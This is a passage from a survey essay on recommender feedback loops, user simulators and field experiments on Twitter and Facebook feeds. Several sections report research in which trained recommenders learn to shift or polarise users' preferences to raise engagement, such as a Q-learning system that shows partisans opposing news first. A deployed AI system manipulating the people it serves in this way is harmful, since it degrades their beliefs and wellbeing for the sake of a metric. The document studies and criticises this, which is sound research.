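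Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. This extra shift appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%. Because the drift was built into the simulation, the results show that selection can amplify such drift, but not that real news feeds cause it.

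Companies also select among models. Suppose a company tests 20 rankers on separate groups of users for six months and keeps those with the most viewing in the final month. This selection would favour any ranker that had changed its users in ways that made them watch more, even if engineers had trained all 20 only to predict the next click. Selection on a fixed log can't directly reward this, because a new ranker can't change people whose responses are already recorded. Long-running live tests exposed ads blindness at Google, but they can also reward a system for changing people if the measure of success is engagement.

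Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different set of users at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it causes. In the small test, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in some small populations with very frequent selection. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems trained explicitly for long-term engagement. Their causal diagram shows a path from a recommendation to the user's hidden opinions, and from there to later clicks and reward. They say that a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations sometimes differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. The greedy recommender in the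 cooking example does not exploit user tampering by this definition, since it would follow the same rule in either world.

Their simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and each user receives 30 recommendations. A "strong left" user initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's probability of clicking articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

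Suppose each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would get only 0.7 clicks, but it would raise her chance of clicking left-wing articles to the 75% limit. The other 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

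After training on five types of user, a Q-learning system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to left-wing users to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and matched the tastes of centrists, whom it could not polarise. It used the same strategy with partisan users who were not included in its training.

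The result depends on the rule that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media users but describe their version as greatly simplified. They used a form of Q-learning that provably finds the best strategy in such a small problem. The experiment therefore shows which strategy earns the most reward in their simulation, but not whether a large commercial system would find a similar strategy among millions of items and noisy clicks.

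The gain from tampering is also uncertain. A cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third and then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned similar rewards. The researchers find this worrying, because training settled on the harmful strategy although a milder one did about as well. But about a third of the random choices would also have shown partisan users the opposing side, so the cruder system polarised people too. A recommender that never used this effect would be a better comparison.

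### Drift without an incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the system's incentive to change users while still training it for long-term results. The method calculates the reward as if the user's tastes had followed some default course, regardless of what the system recommended. In Bob's case, the system would score later conspiracy videos by the tastes he would have had if he had never become a conspiracy theorist, so it would gain nothing by changing him. The system may still change Bob, but only as a side effect.

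They tested this in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Users' interests still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. Even random recommendations changed their interests, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes their interests more because it repeatedly shows each person the same topics.

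Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only where tastes are "stable", meaning that a deliberate campaign might change them but unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. They also say that stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful case would disprove it. Nobody has shown that political beliefs are stable when a user reads a feed personalised by one company every day.

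A short horizon does not always solve the problem. In the example of misleading headlines, a myopic system would keep showing headline Q until users stopped trusting it, while a system with a longer horizon could learn that losing trust reduces clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon can therefore discourage some kinds of influence while making others worthwhile. They also define incentives more broadly than Farquhar and colleagues do. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive to change users if every best strategy changes them compared with doing nothing, so even a myopic system can have such an incentive. The two groups agree about what the system would do and differ only on whether to call it an incentive.

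### Estimating the change before launch

If both incentives and side effects can change people, a team would like to predict the total change before it launches anything. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to do this from an ordinary log. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on past lists and choices to estimate what each user wants at each moment.
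2. Simulate the new recommender by letting it offer a list, drawing a choice from the estimated tastes, adding that choice to the user's history and repeating.
3. Compare the resulting tastes with those the user would have had under some acceptable alternative.

The first step depends on an assumption about how preferences determine choices. If a user's share of clicks on conspiracy videos rises from 10% to 40%, she may like them more or be choosing less carefully, and the clicks alone are not enough to tell which. The researchers assume a standard formula in which the chance of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value to the user, and they argue that the problem is too hard to solve without some such assumption. The second step requires a log from a varied set of past recommenders, because the network has to predict how people respond to sequences that those recommenders may rarely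 have produced.

For the third step, they score every chosen item by the user's current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations, which they call "natural". They then add the three scores. A conspiracy video worth 2 by her current tastes but −1 by each of the other two gets a total of 0, while a cooking video worth 1 by all three gets 3.

They tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that are easier for the recommender to satisfy. The simulation also makes people more predictable when they hold certain tastes, so a system gains by steering them there. With full knowledge of how these users behave, the results were:

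| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Long-term, trained on the total | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by giving people things they would originally have valued at about nothing. The myopic one shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The third recommender, which was trained to maximise the total, did much better on it. Engagement fell from 7.5 to 5.3, or about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it without other reasons.

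A real team would have only the trained network, not the users' true tastes. When the researchers trained and judged recommenders using the network alone, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's estimated total was 7.2, when the true figure was 3.4. The estimates were good enough to choose between these two systems, but they understated the harm done by the worse one. Nobody can make the same check on real people, because their tastes have no recorded true value.

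### Passive users and contested baselines

The simulated users in these models mostly accept what is recommended, whereas real users can close the app, search for something else or stop clicking. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a user who deliberately clicks less to limit how far a social recommender shifts her opinion. Reducing her clicking over time limits the shift more than clicking at a fixed lower rate, and in the long run the recommendations stop affecting her opinion directly, but she also gets less out of the service. This defence depends on her noticing the influence and objecting to it, which someone who has come to enjoy conspiracy videos may not do.

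Another objection is that changing people's preferences is often good, as when a music service introduces someone to jazz or a good argument changes a voter's mind. Krueger and colleagues prefer a recommender with no incentive either to change tastes or to hold them in place. Carroll and colleagues likewise do not want the penalty in their 2022 paper to hold tastes in place, but it flags some harmless changes because it treats only changes close to its chosen baselines as safe.

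Everything then depends on the baseline, and each candidate has problems. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives for systems whose users may change, including these five:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The user at the end | Approves any change that the user comes to endorse |
| The user at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
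| The user as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |

Serving a person's initial tastes can even make them miserable. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to become a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial wishes will push him into that life and keep him there. On a platform, years of recommendations may also have shaped users' "initial" tastes before a team starts measuring them.

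Random recommendations are not neutral either. In the 2022 simulation, they moved people's tastes in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. On a real site, a random feed would reflect whatever people upload, so if they uploaded many conspiracy videos, the "natural" baseline would shift towards conspiracies. The researchers would have preferred to compare with a person who could see and consider everything available, but no such person exists.

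The 2024 paper introduces the strictest of the eight objectives, which allows a change only if every version of the user would prefer it to having no system at all. A language course might pass, if the person wants to learn beforehand and is glad afterwards. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes, because his original self objects to any conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard will work everywhere, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends with changing wishes without having settled the question in theory.

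## 2018 to 2026: simulated users as a test before launch

The simulations of Bob and the cooking fan explored what could happen if people followed certain rules. Companies have a more practical use for simulation, which is to test a new recommender before real people see it. In these tests, programs called simulated users stand in for people. Old logs contain no responses to items the old system never showed, and almost none to a tenth view of headline Q, but simulated users can produce responses in both cases. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) adds that developers can run many of these tests in parallel without exposing customers to a bad system.

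A simulator has four parts:

1. The state describes the user, for example by a number for her interest in each topic. The recommender usually can't see it.
2. The choice rule turns the state and the recommended items into a response, such as a click.
3. The update rule changes the state after each response.
4. The score adds up the responses so that testers can compare recommenders.

The recommender picks an item, the simulated user responds and changes state, and the recommender learns from the response. This cycle repeats thousands of times.

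Rohde, Bonner and colleagues (2018), in *RecoGym*, built a simulator for online advertising at Criteo. Its simulated shoppers alternate between browsing a shop and visiting other sites, where the recommender shows them ads for the shop's products. The score is the number of clicks, and the chance of a click is:

click rate = f(interest shown in the shop + noise)

Here f is a function that rises with interest. With no noise, simulated users click most on ads for the products they browse most, so an offline score based on browsing would rank recommenders correctly. More noise weakens that link, so researchers can choose how far offline and live results diverge. They can also make users tire of repeated ads. But once a click brings a user back to the shop, the chance of a purchase is always the same. The simulator therefore can't represent a misleading ad that attracts clicks but no sales, so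 it would never reveal a recommender that games clicks.

*RecSim* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Google's version, a kit for building simulators with different assumptions. In one of its ready-made settings, when a user clicks on a category she already likes, her interest in it will probably increase. According to *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), the goal in that setting is to keep her engaged for as long as possible.

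Other designers have written harm into the rules. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) divides items into "chocolate", which gets more engagement now, and "kale", which improves engagement later. A running total p tracks what the user has consumed:

new p = β × p + 1 after kale, or β × p − 1 after chocolate

If β is 0.9, consuming only kale brings p close to 10, and consuming only chocolate brings it close to −10. Users with a higher p are more satisfied and engage more with whatever comes next. A recommender that maximizes immediate clicks will therefore visibly reduce satisfaction and later engagement in this simulator. Even the best long-term strategy recommends chocolate once satisfaction is high enough.

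### Eleven recommenders in six environments

Krauth and colleagues used simulators to study whether offline scores predict online results, a question Booking.com and Amazon had studied with live customers. Their package, RecLab, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The recommenders included a random picker, a list of the items with the highest average ratings (TopPop), several kinds of matrix factorisation and two neural networks. An "oracle" could read users' true current ratings.

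In two of the environments, users liked or disliked whole topics, and in one of these their tastes changed. Two others represented each user and item as a short list of numbers, and one of these environments was fitted to MovieLens ratings. In the last two, one of which was Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users knew part of each item's value and chose from a list.

The larger environments had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The researchers picked 100,000 user-item pairs at random, collected the simulated ratings, and computed each recommender's RMSE and nDCG on held-out parts of this data. They then ran each recommender "live". At every step, it recommended an item to each user in a random sample, the users rated their items, and the recommender retrained on all the ratings so far. The live measure was the mean rating of the recommended items.

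Better offline scores were associated with higher live ratings in all six environments, but beyond a certain nDCG, further improvement added little to the ratings. Krauth and colleagues suggest that real platforms with plenty of data may already have reached this point, and might gain more from measuring new things about users and items than from better algorithms.

Some recommenders did not follow the pattern. One of the neural networks began barely better than the random picker but quickly matched the best recommenders once it could learn from responses to its own recommendations. A form of matrix factorisation that had been among the best with 100,000 initial ratings finished behind a simpler form with only 1,000. Adding some random recommendations helped the more complex form but not the simpler one, although both became better at predicting ratings across the whole collection.

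Two features of RecLab's design made good agreement between offline and live results more likely. First, the researchers sampled the offline data uniformly, which removes exposure bias, to isolate the effects of retraining and changing tastes. No company's ordinary log is sampled this way, and on KuaiRec, conventional logs had largely reversed the order of models. Second, the offline and live measures both used users' ratings, much as Amazon's both used purchases. RecLab is therefore good evidence that offline scores can work with a fair sample and a matching label, but it provides little evidence about the logs companies actually have.

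### When a change in taste counts as success

In the environment with changing tastes, a user's liking for each of K topics starts at a random value that averages about 3. Each recommendation then changes it:

- liking for the recommended topic rises by a
- liking for every other topic falls by a ÷ (K − 1)

The rating is the user's liking for the topic plus noise, minus a boredom penalty if she has seen too much of that topic recently.

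Suppose there are 11 topics, a is 0.1, and a user likes each topic at 3. After 15 cooking videos, her liking has risen to 4.5 for cooking and fallen to 2.85 for each of the other ten topics. Her total across all topics is still 33, so she likes the site's collection no more than before. But if the site shows her only cooking videos and she doesn't get bored, her ratings rise by half, from 3 to 4.5.

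TopPop had a similar effect. Its nDCG was very close to the random picker's, and when tastes were fixed, it did no better than random live either. When tastes could change, its live ratings rose well above random, and by the end users' average liking for two of the topics was above 4.5. The ratings rose because TopPop showed everyone the same few topics until they liked them.

Krauth and colleagues point out that offline metrics do not capture this effect. It does show up in their live metric, but as an improvement. A team that saw only the two scores would conclude that the offline test had underrated TopPop. If the team had judged each item by users' initial tastes, as Carroll and colleagues did, TopPop would probably have looked about as good as random. Initial tastes are a contested baseline, but mean rating alone doesn't show whether a recommender found good items or changed what people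 consider good.

### What the rules leave out

A simulator can show only the effects its rules allow. RecLab's environments have no publishers who adapt to the recommender, so they could not have shown what happened on Facebook after 2018. The rules can also hide a recommender's strengths. TopPop did no better than random under fixed tastes partly because the designers had spread those tastes evenly, so no topic was generally popular. Krauth and colleagues argue that success in simulation guarantees nothing, but that failure is strong evidence against a recommender. TopPop's result is a reason to doubt that failure is such strong evidence, because real collections contain items that most people like.

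Simulated users can serve as stress tests without being realistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and instead designs artificial users to probe extreme cases. Such tests can reveal what a recommender might do to someone with unusual habits, but not how many such people there are.

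Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, distinguish simulators that reproduce a real system from those that isolate one mechanism. In the 1950s, US Army engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated it with measurements from the bay. Tests on the model suggested that a proposed dam would not improve the water supply and would cause an ecological disaster. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to separate two groups, but it does not represent any real city. Many simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model, although a test before launch has to reproduce a particular real system, as the bay model did.

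Even as theory, the simulations are hard to compare because they measure different things. Winecoff and colleagues examined four studies of "filter bubbles", which form when recommendations narrow what people see and like. Jiang and colleagues measured how one user's interests changed over time, while Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between users. A third study found that recommendations kept each user's range from narrowing but made users more alike, so whether it showed a filter bubble depended on the measure.

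Winecoff's team also spent months reproducing Chaney and colleagues' results, and found that changing one of hundreds of lines of code could reverse the main conclusion. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the person the algorithm considered most similar, while Winecoff's team had at first paired people by their true tastes. Suppose Ann and Bea both love cooking, but the algorithm mistakes Ann for a cycling fan like Carl and recommends much the same items to Ann and Carl. The algorithm seems to make people too similar if the researchers pair Ann with Carl, but less similar than a perfect recommender would if they pair her with Bea.

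With the second pairing, matrix factorisation and matching by attributes made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both definitions are reasonable, and Chaney and colleagues' finding that randomly paired users also became more alike does not depend on which one is used. But if a company used such a simulator to decide whether to launch a recommender, its decision could depend on the definition it chose.

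### Users who follow recommendations blindly

How simulated users choose items can matter as much as what the test measures. Researchers have found that automated accounts that follow YouTube's recommendations reach increasingly extreme videos, while studies of real people's browsing suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulator in which both findings are true.

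It has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 items each and appeal strongly to only a few people. At each step, the recommender offers a user 20 items that people with similar histories have chosen. The researchers first let all the users choose according to their tastes, to give the recommender a history to learn from. They then started new users with one item each and compared two choice rules:

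- a blind user picks one of the 20 items at random
- a selective user picks an item with a probability proportional to its value to her

Blind users saw more and more extreme items wherever they started. For those who began with a far-right item, far-right items rose from about 13% of recommendations, roughly their share of the whole collection, to about 17% after 20 steps. Selective users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items.

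Suppose 3 of the 20 items are far right, and a centrist values each of these at 0.1 and each of the others at 1. A user who picks blindly has a 15% chance of picking a far-right item, while a selective centrist's chance is 0.3 ÷ 17.3, or less than 2%. Her choice then becomes part of her history, so the next list is likely to contain fewer far-right items.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say a recommender "amplifies" a topic when a user consumes more of it than she would if she chose from the whole collection according to her tastes. By this standard, the recommender reduced selective users' consumption of extreme items on average. The same recommender therefore looks dangerous or harmless depending on how the simulated users choose.

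The researchers compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that the two sets of findings can be compatible, but not that it explains what happens on YouTube. They also tried only one set of parameters, and their simulated users' tastes never change. Selective users might drift too if watching one far-right video made the next more appealing, as in Jiang and colleagues' model.

Some simulation results depend less on how readily people accept recommendations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, the acceptance rate changed how varied each person's consumption was at the start, but did not prevent the later decline in variety.

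### A simulator tested against a launch

Researchers have to check a simulator's rules by comparing its forecasts with what real people do. One of the most thorough comparisons comes from YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick artists they like from a scrolling list. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, trained a simulator on logs from this screen. One neural network generates a user's tastes, based on what past users went on to play. Another determines whether the simulated user selects each artist and when she stops. The simulated users then interacted with the real service's software.

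The team used the simulator to forecast the effect of a new method for choosing which artists to show. It also ran a live test, and later launched the method. The table gives changes relative to the old method, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
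| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer than the live test to the result after launch. But all three intervals for artists selected include zero, so the closer match could be partly luck. The last row also compares periods before and after the launch, which assumes that nothing else changed.

The simulation's narrower intervals make its results look more certain than they are. Adding simulated users reduces random error, but any mistake in the model of how people behave affects all of those users. Hsu and colleagues make this distinction and call for separate estimates of how wrong the model might be.

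In a later comparison, the simulator ranked three settings of the method by artists selected in the same order as a large live test. When the researchers split that live test into three smaller ones, only one reproduced the full test's order. The simulator did worse on the number of artists shown. It predicted the largest increase, 0.75%, for a setting that reduced the number by 0.29% in the live test, though both figures were very uncertain.

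Hsu and colleagues think the simulator worked because the new methods were not radically different from the old ones and the logs contained varied behaviour. They also warn that, as with the estimates at Criteo, underrating a good method may do more lasting harm than overrating a bad one, because a team may never test a method that looks bad.

People go through this screen only once, so the simulator did not have to predict boredom, lost trust or changing tastes. Its success is little evidence that it could predict them.

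### Language models in the role of viewers

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models as simulated users. They describe a person to the model and ask what that person would do, instead of writing a choice rule. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such simulator, Agent4Rec, with 1,000 agents run by the model then behind ChatGPT. Each agent received a summary of a real MovieLens user's tastes, based on 25 of the films that person had rated, and a description of how active, conformist and varied the person's viewing was. The simulator showed the agent four films per page, and the agent could watch films, rate them, go to the next page or leave. A memory recorded what the agent had seen and its simulated satisfaction and fatigue.

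To test the agents, the researchers gave each 20 films and asked which ones its human counterpart had watched. The agents' picks were right 69% of the time when the person had watched half the films, but only 21% of the time when the person had watched one in ten. In both cases the agents found about three-quarters of the watched films, but they also picked many that the person hadn't watched. Their overall accuracy in the one-in-ten test was 62%, while an agent that rejected every film would have scored 90%. That test is closer to normal use, because real users ignore most of what a feed shows them.

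The agents also gave very few one- or two-star ratings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's knowledge of films, which lets an agent avoid bad ones. This seriously limits the agents' use for detecting clickbait, because someone who already knows what an article says can't be disappointed by it after clicking the headline.

Agents were more satisfied with standard recommendation algorithms than with random or popular films, which agrees with the usual offline results. The researchers also retrained one recommender on the agents' choices four times, and its recommendations covered fewer and fewer genres. They present this as evidence that Agent4Rec can reproduce filter bubbles. But they did not check whether recommendations narrow similarly with real viewers, and repeatedly retraining a recommender on choices from its own lists could narrow its recommendations even if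 the agents were unrealistic.

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave their agents personalities, descriptions of film thumbnails and, because language models tend to be too positive, an instruction about how picky to be. On the same kind of test with MovieLens films, the agents' accuracy was 79% when half the films were correct and 68% when one in ten was. Bougie and Watanabe also report that using these agents to adjust a recommender's settings raised engagement among real users. This result supports using agents to improve engagement, but it does not test whether agents can tell when engagement is a poor goal.

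### Comparisons with real experiments

*AgentA/B* (2025) had agents shop on Amazon.com with either the full panel of search filters or a shorter one. The two groups differed in the same direction as in a large parallel test on people. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would match the direction of a single test half the time. The paper presents agents as a complement to live tests, not a replacement.

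Hut and Masoero (2026) at Amazon used many more experiments in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulating 67 comparisons from past A/B tests of marketing messages. Those tests had measured how often customers clicked. For each comparison, they used 1,000 agents, each based on a real customer who had taken part, and showed every agent both versions of the message.

| Way of predicting which version won | Agreement with the A/B test |
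|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Always choosing the new version | 57% |
| Simulated customers | 70% |
| Repeating the A/B test | 69% |

The last row is an estimate of how often two runs of the same noisy experiment would agree. By this measure, the agents did as well as a repeat of the experiment, but some of the agreement may arise because they tended to favour the new version, which also won most of the real tests. Hut and Masoero conclude that the result is not clear evidence that the agents can predict the direction of an effect. Decisions to launch, reject or wait based on the agents' results matched those from the A/B tests 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

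The agents also exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by comparing simulated and real behaviour from before each test, which reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 experiments. But most of the real effects were small, so shrinking almost any exaggerated forecast towards zero would also have reduced the error.

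### Customers who never leave

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) found an error that does not affect all simulated customers equally, which makes it harder to correct than a uniform exaggeration. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen had a language model read the start of each conversation and write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

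The simulated messages were only 0.09 points too keen for people who eventually bought, but 0.40 points too keen for those who did not. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, while simulated non-buyers did so in only 13.5%. Telling the model that it could lose interest cut the average error to a fifth but hardly changed the gap between the two groups, because the model now made buyers too reluctant.

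In Chen's study of sales conversations, simulated customers were considering the offer 75% of the time after a sales pitch, compared with 45% for real customers. A company that trained a sales agent on such simulated customers would reward it for applying pressure that drives real people away. Chen did not study feeds, but training a recommender on simulated users who rarely leave could lead to the same mistake with headline Q. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also notes that many simulators based on language models still rely on scripted interactions, which limits how coherently they can behave over time.

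Using several language models does not remove the problem if they are wrong in the same way. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they could agree and still all be wrong.

Some shared errors cancel in a comparison. If simulated users click both P and Q 10 percentage points too often, the difference between the two is still right. But if they overlook the disappointment that follows Q, the error affects only Q and does not cancel. Zerhoudi found that about 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it canceled when two countries were compared. Disagreement between models also predicted errors better in these comparisons than in the figures for single countries. Yet even when Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of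 comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons that could be judged were off by more than 10 percentage points.

A more modest use of simulated users is to look for specific faults. *SR-Agent* (2026), a system for online shops, has a language model read a customer's history, review a list of recommendations from that customer's point of view and describe what is wrong with the list. A person can check these complaints directly, unlike a forecast of next year's retention. But the complaints are about current recommendations and don't predict how customers or sellers will adapt to those recommendations.

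### No documented warning of a harmful loop

There is no documented case in which a simulator predicted a harmful feedback loop on a real platform before launch and live data later confirmed it. Researchers could compare forecasts from the YouTube Music and Amazon simulators with real results, but each forecast concerned a single screen or message. RecLab and Agent4Rec simulated loops, but nobody compared the results with what happened to real users over time.

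Simulators may still be able to give such warnings. If a company believed a warning, it would cancel the launch, so the predicted harm would never happen and the public would probably never hear of the warning. Companies also rarely publish failed designs. To confirm a warning, a company would have to record the forecast first, launch the system to a small group anyway, and follow that group for months. For a loop that involves publishers, it would also need a separate market, like the ones at Weixin Channels.

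Facebook's 2018 ranking change illustrates how difficult such a forecast would be. To predict how publishers and political parties would respond, a simulator would have needed artificial publishers that tried different kinds of post and repeated whatever earned the most points. This is technically possible, as Hsu and colleagues mention that Meta has run simulated scammers and spammers on its own production software. But a team that thought of adding such publishers would already have suspected the problem, like the Facebook employee who questioned the weight of reaction emojis. If the artificial publishers behaved realistically, the simulator could then have helped the team estimate how fast the feed would change or which weights would limit the damage.

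Researchers could test simulators on past launches by giving them only what the company knew beforehand and comparing their forecasts with what happened. Designers of hand-written simulators who already know the outcome may choose rules that produce it. Language models have a similar problem because their training data probably includes accounts of what happened at Facebook and YouTube. A fair test would need a launch whose effects were not yet public.

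## 2020 to 2026: outside experiments on deployed feeds

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely test a recommender before its launch, but since 2020 they have experimented on feeds already in use. Some joined a project in which Meta changed the feeds of volunteers. Others wrote browser extensions that record or rearrange the posts on a page, or used a setting that lets people turn the ranking off. Many compared the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

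### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and first released the results that year. For each of 806 American users, they saved the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from followed accounts. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

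The table shows how much the ranked feed differs from the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of chronological ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
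| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17). The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of every other emotion in the survey, including anger.

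Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, there is therefore evidence that engagement rose while users valued what they saw less, which is the divergence needed to show gaming. However, the two measurements come from different experiments, and Twitter's covered the whole feed rather than political tweets alone. Users valued the ranked feed as a whole slightly more than the chronological one, so the case for gaming is limited to political tweets.

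Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that each reader most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's feed.

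Many tweets tied because readers could answer only yes, no or indifferent. If someone said yes to 14 tweets, their answers didn't determine which ten to show, so the researchers first chose among ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not lean further towards the reader's own side. A platform would have a much larger pool of tweets to choose from, and half of the researchers' pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking.

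The study holds constant whom people follow and compares the algorithm's selection of tweets with what those people say they would choose. It does not measure lasting effects. It may understate the algorithm's influence, because people may have followed some accounts only after the algorithm showed them those accounts, and users may already write tweets to suit the algorithm. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

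Replies may explain part of the gap between engagement and stated preference. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked participants about their values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the ranking promoted. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

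Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At the highest weight, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total score if all other actions were likes. Comments had a similarly large weight in Facebook's 2018 formula.

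The study covers both the algorithm's selection and users' behaviour, but it is observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. Of the 961 actions it recorded, only about 65 would have been replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger, causal test.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Meta let academics change users' feeds during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

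A summary by the research team, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives these results for Facebook:

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Relative change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

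People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut people's time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79), but it did not significantly alter their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This experiment measures the effect of the whole ranking system on people who already had accounts, friends and habits. It does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that Meta's algorithm also demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, a penalty that a chronological feed removes. The rise in untrustworthy content may come from removing that penalty, and the fall in uncivil content may come from no longer ranking posts by predicted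 engagement.

Two related experiments each changed one part of the feed. The first removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had identified as a problem. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half, and participants knew less about the news. The other experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics, which also reduced uncivil content and misinformation. Neither experiment detected a change in polarisation.

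### The emergency changes of November 2020

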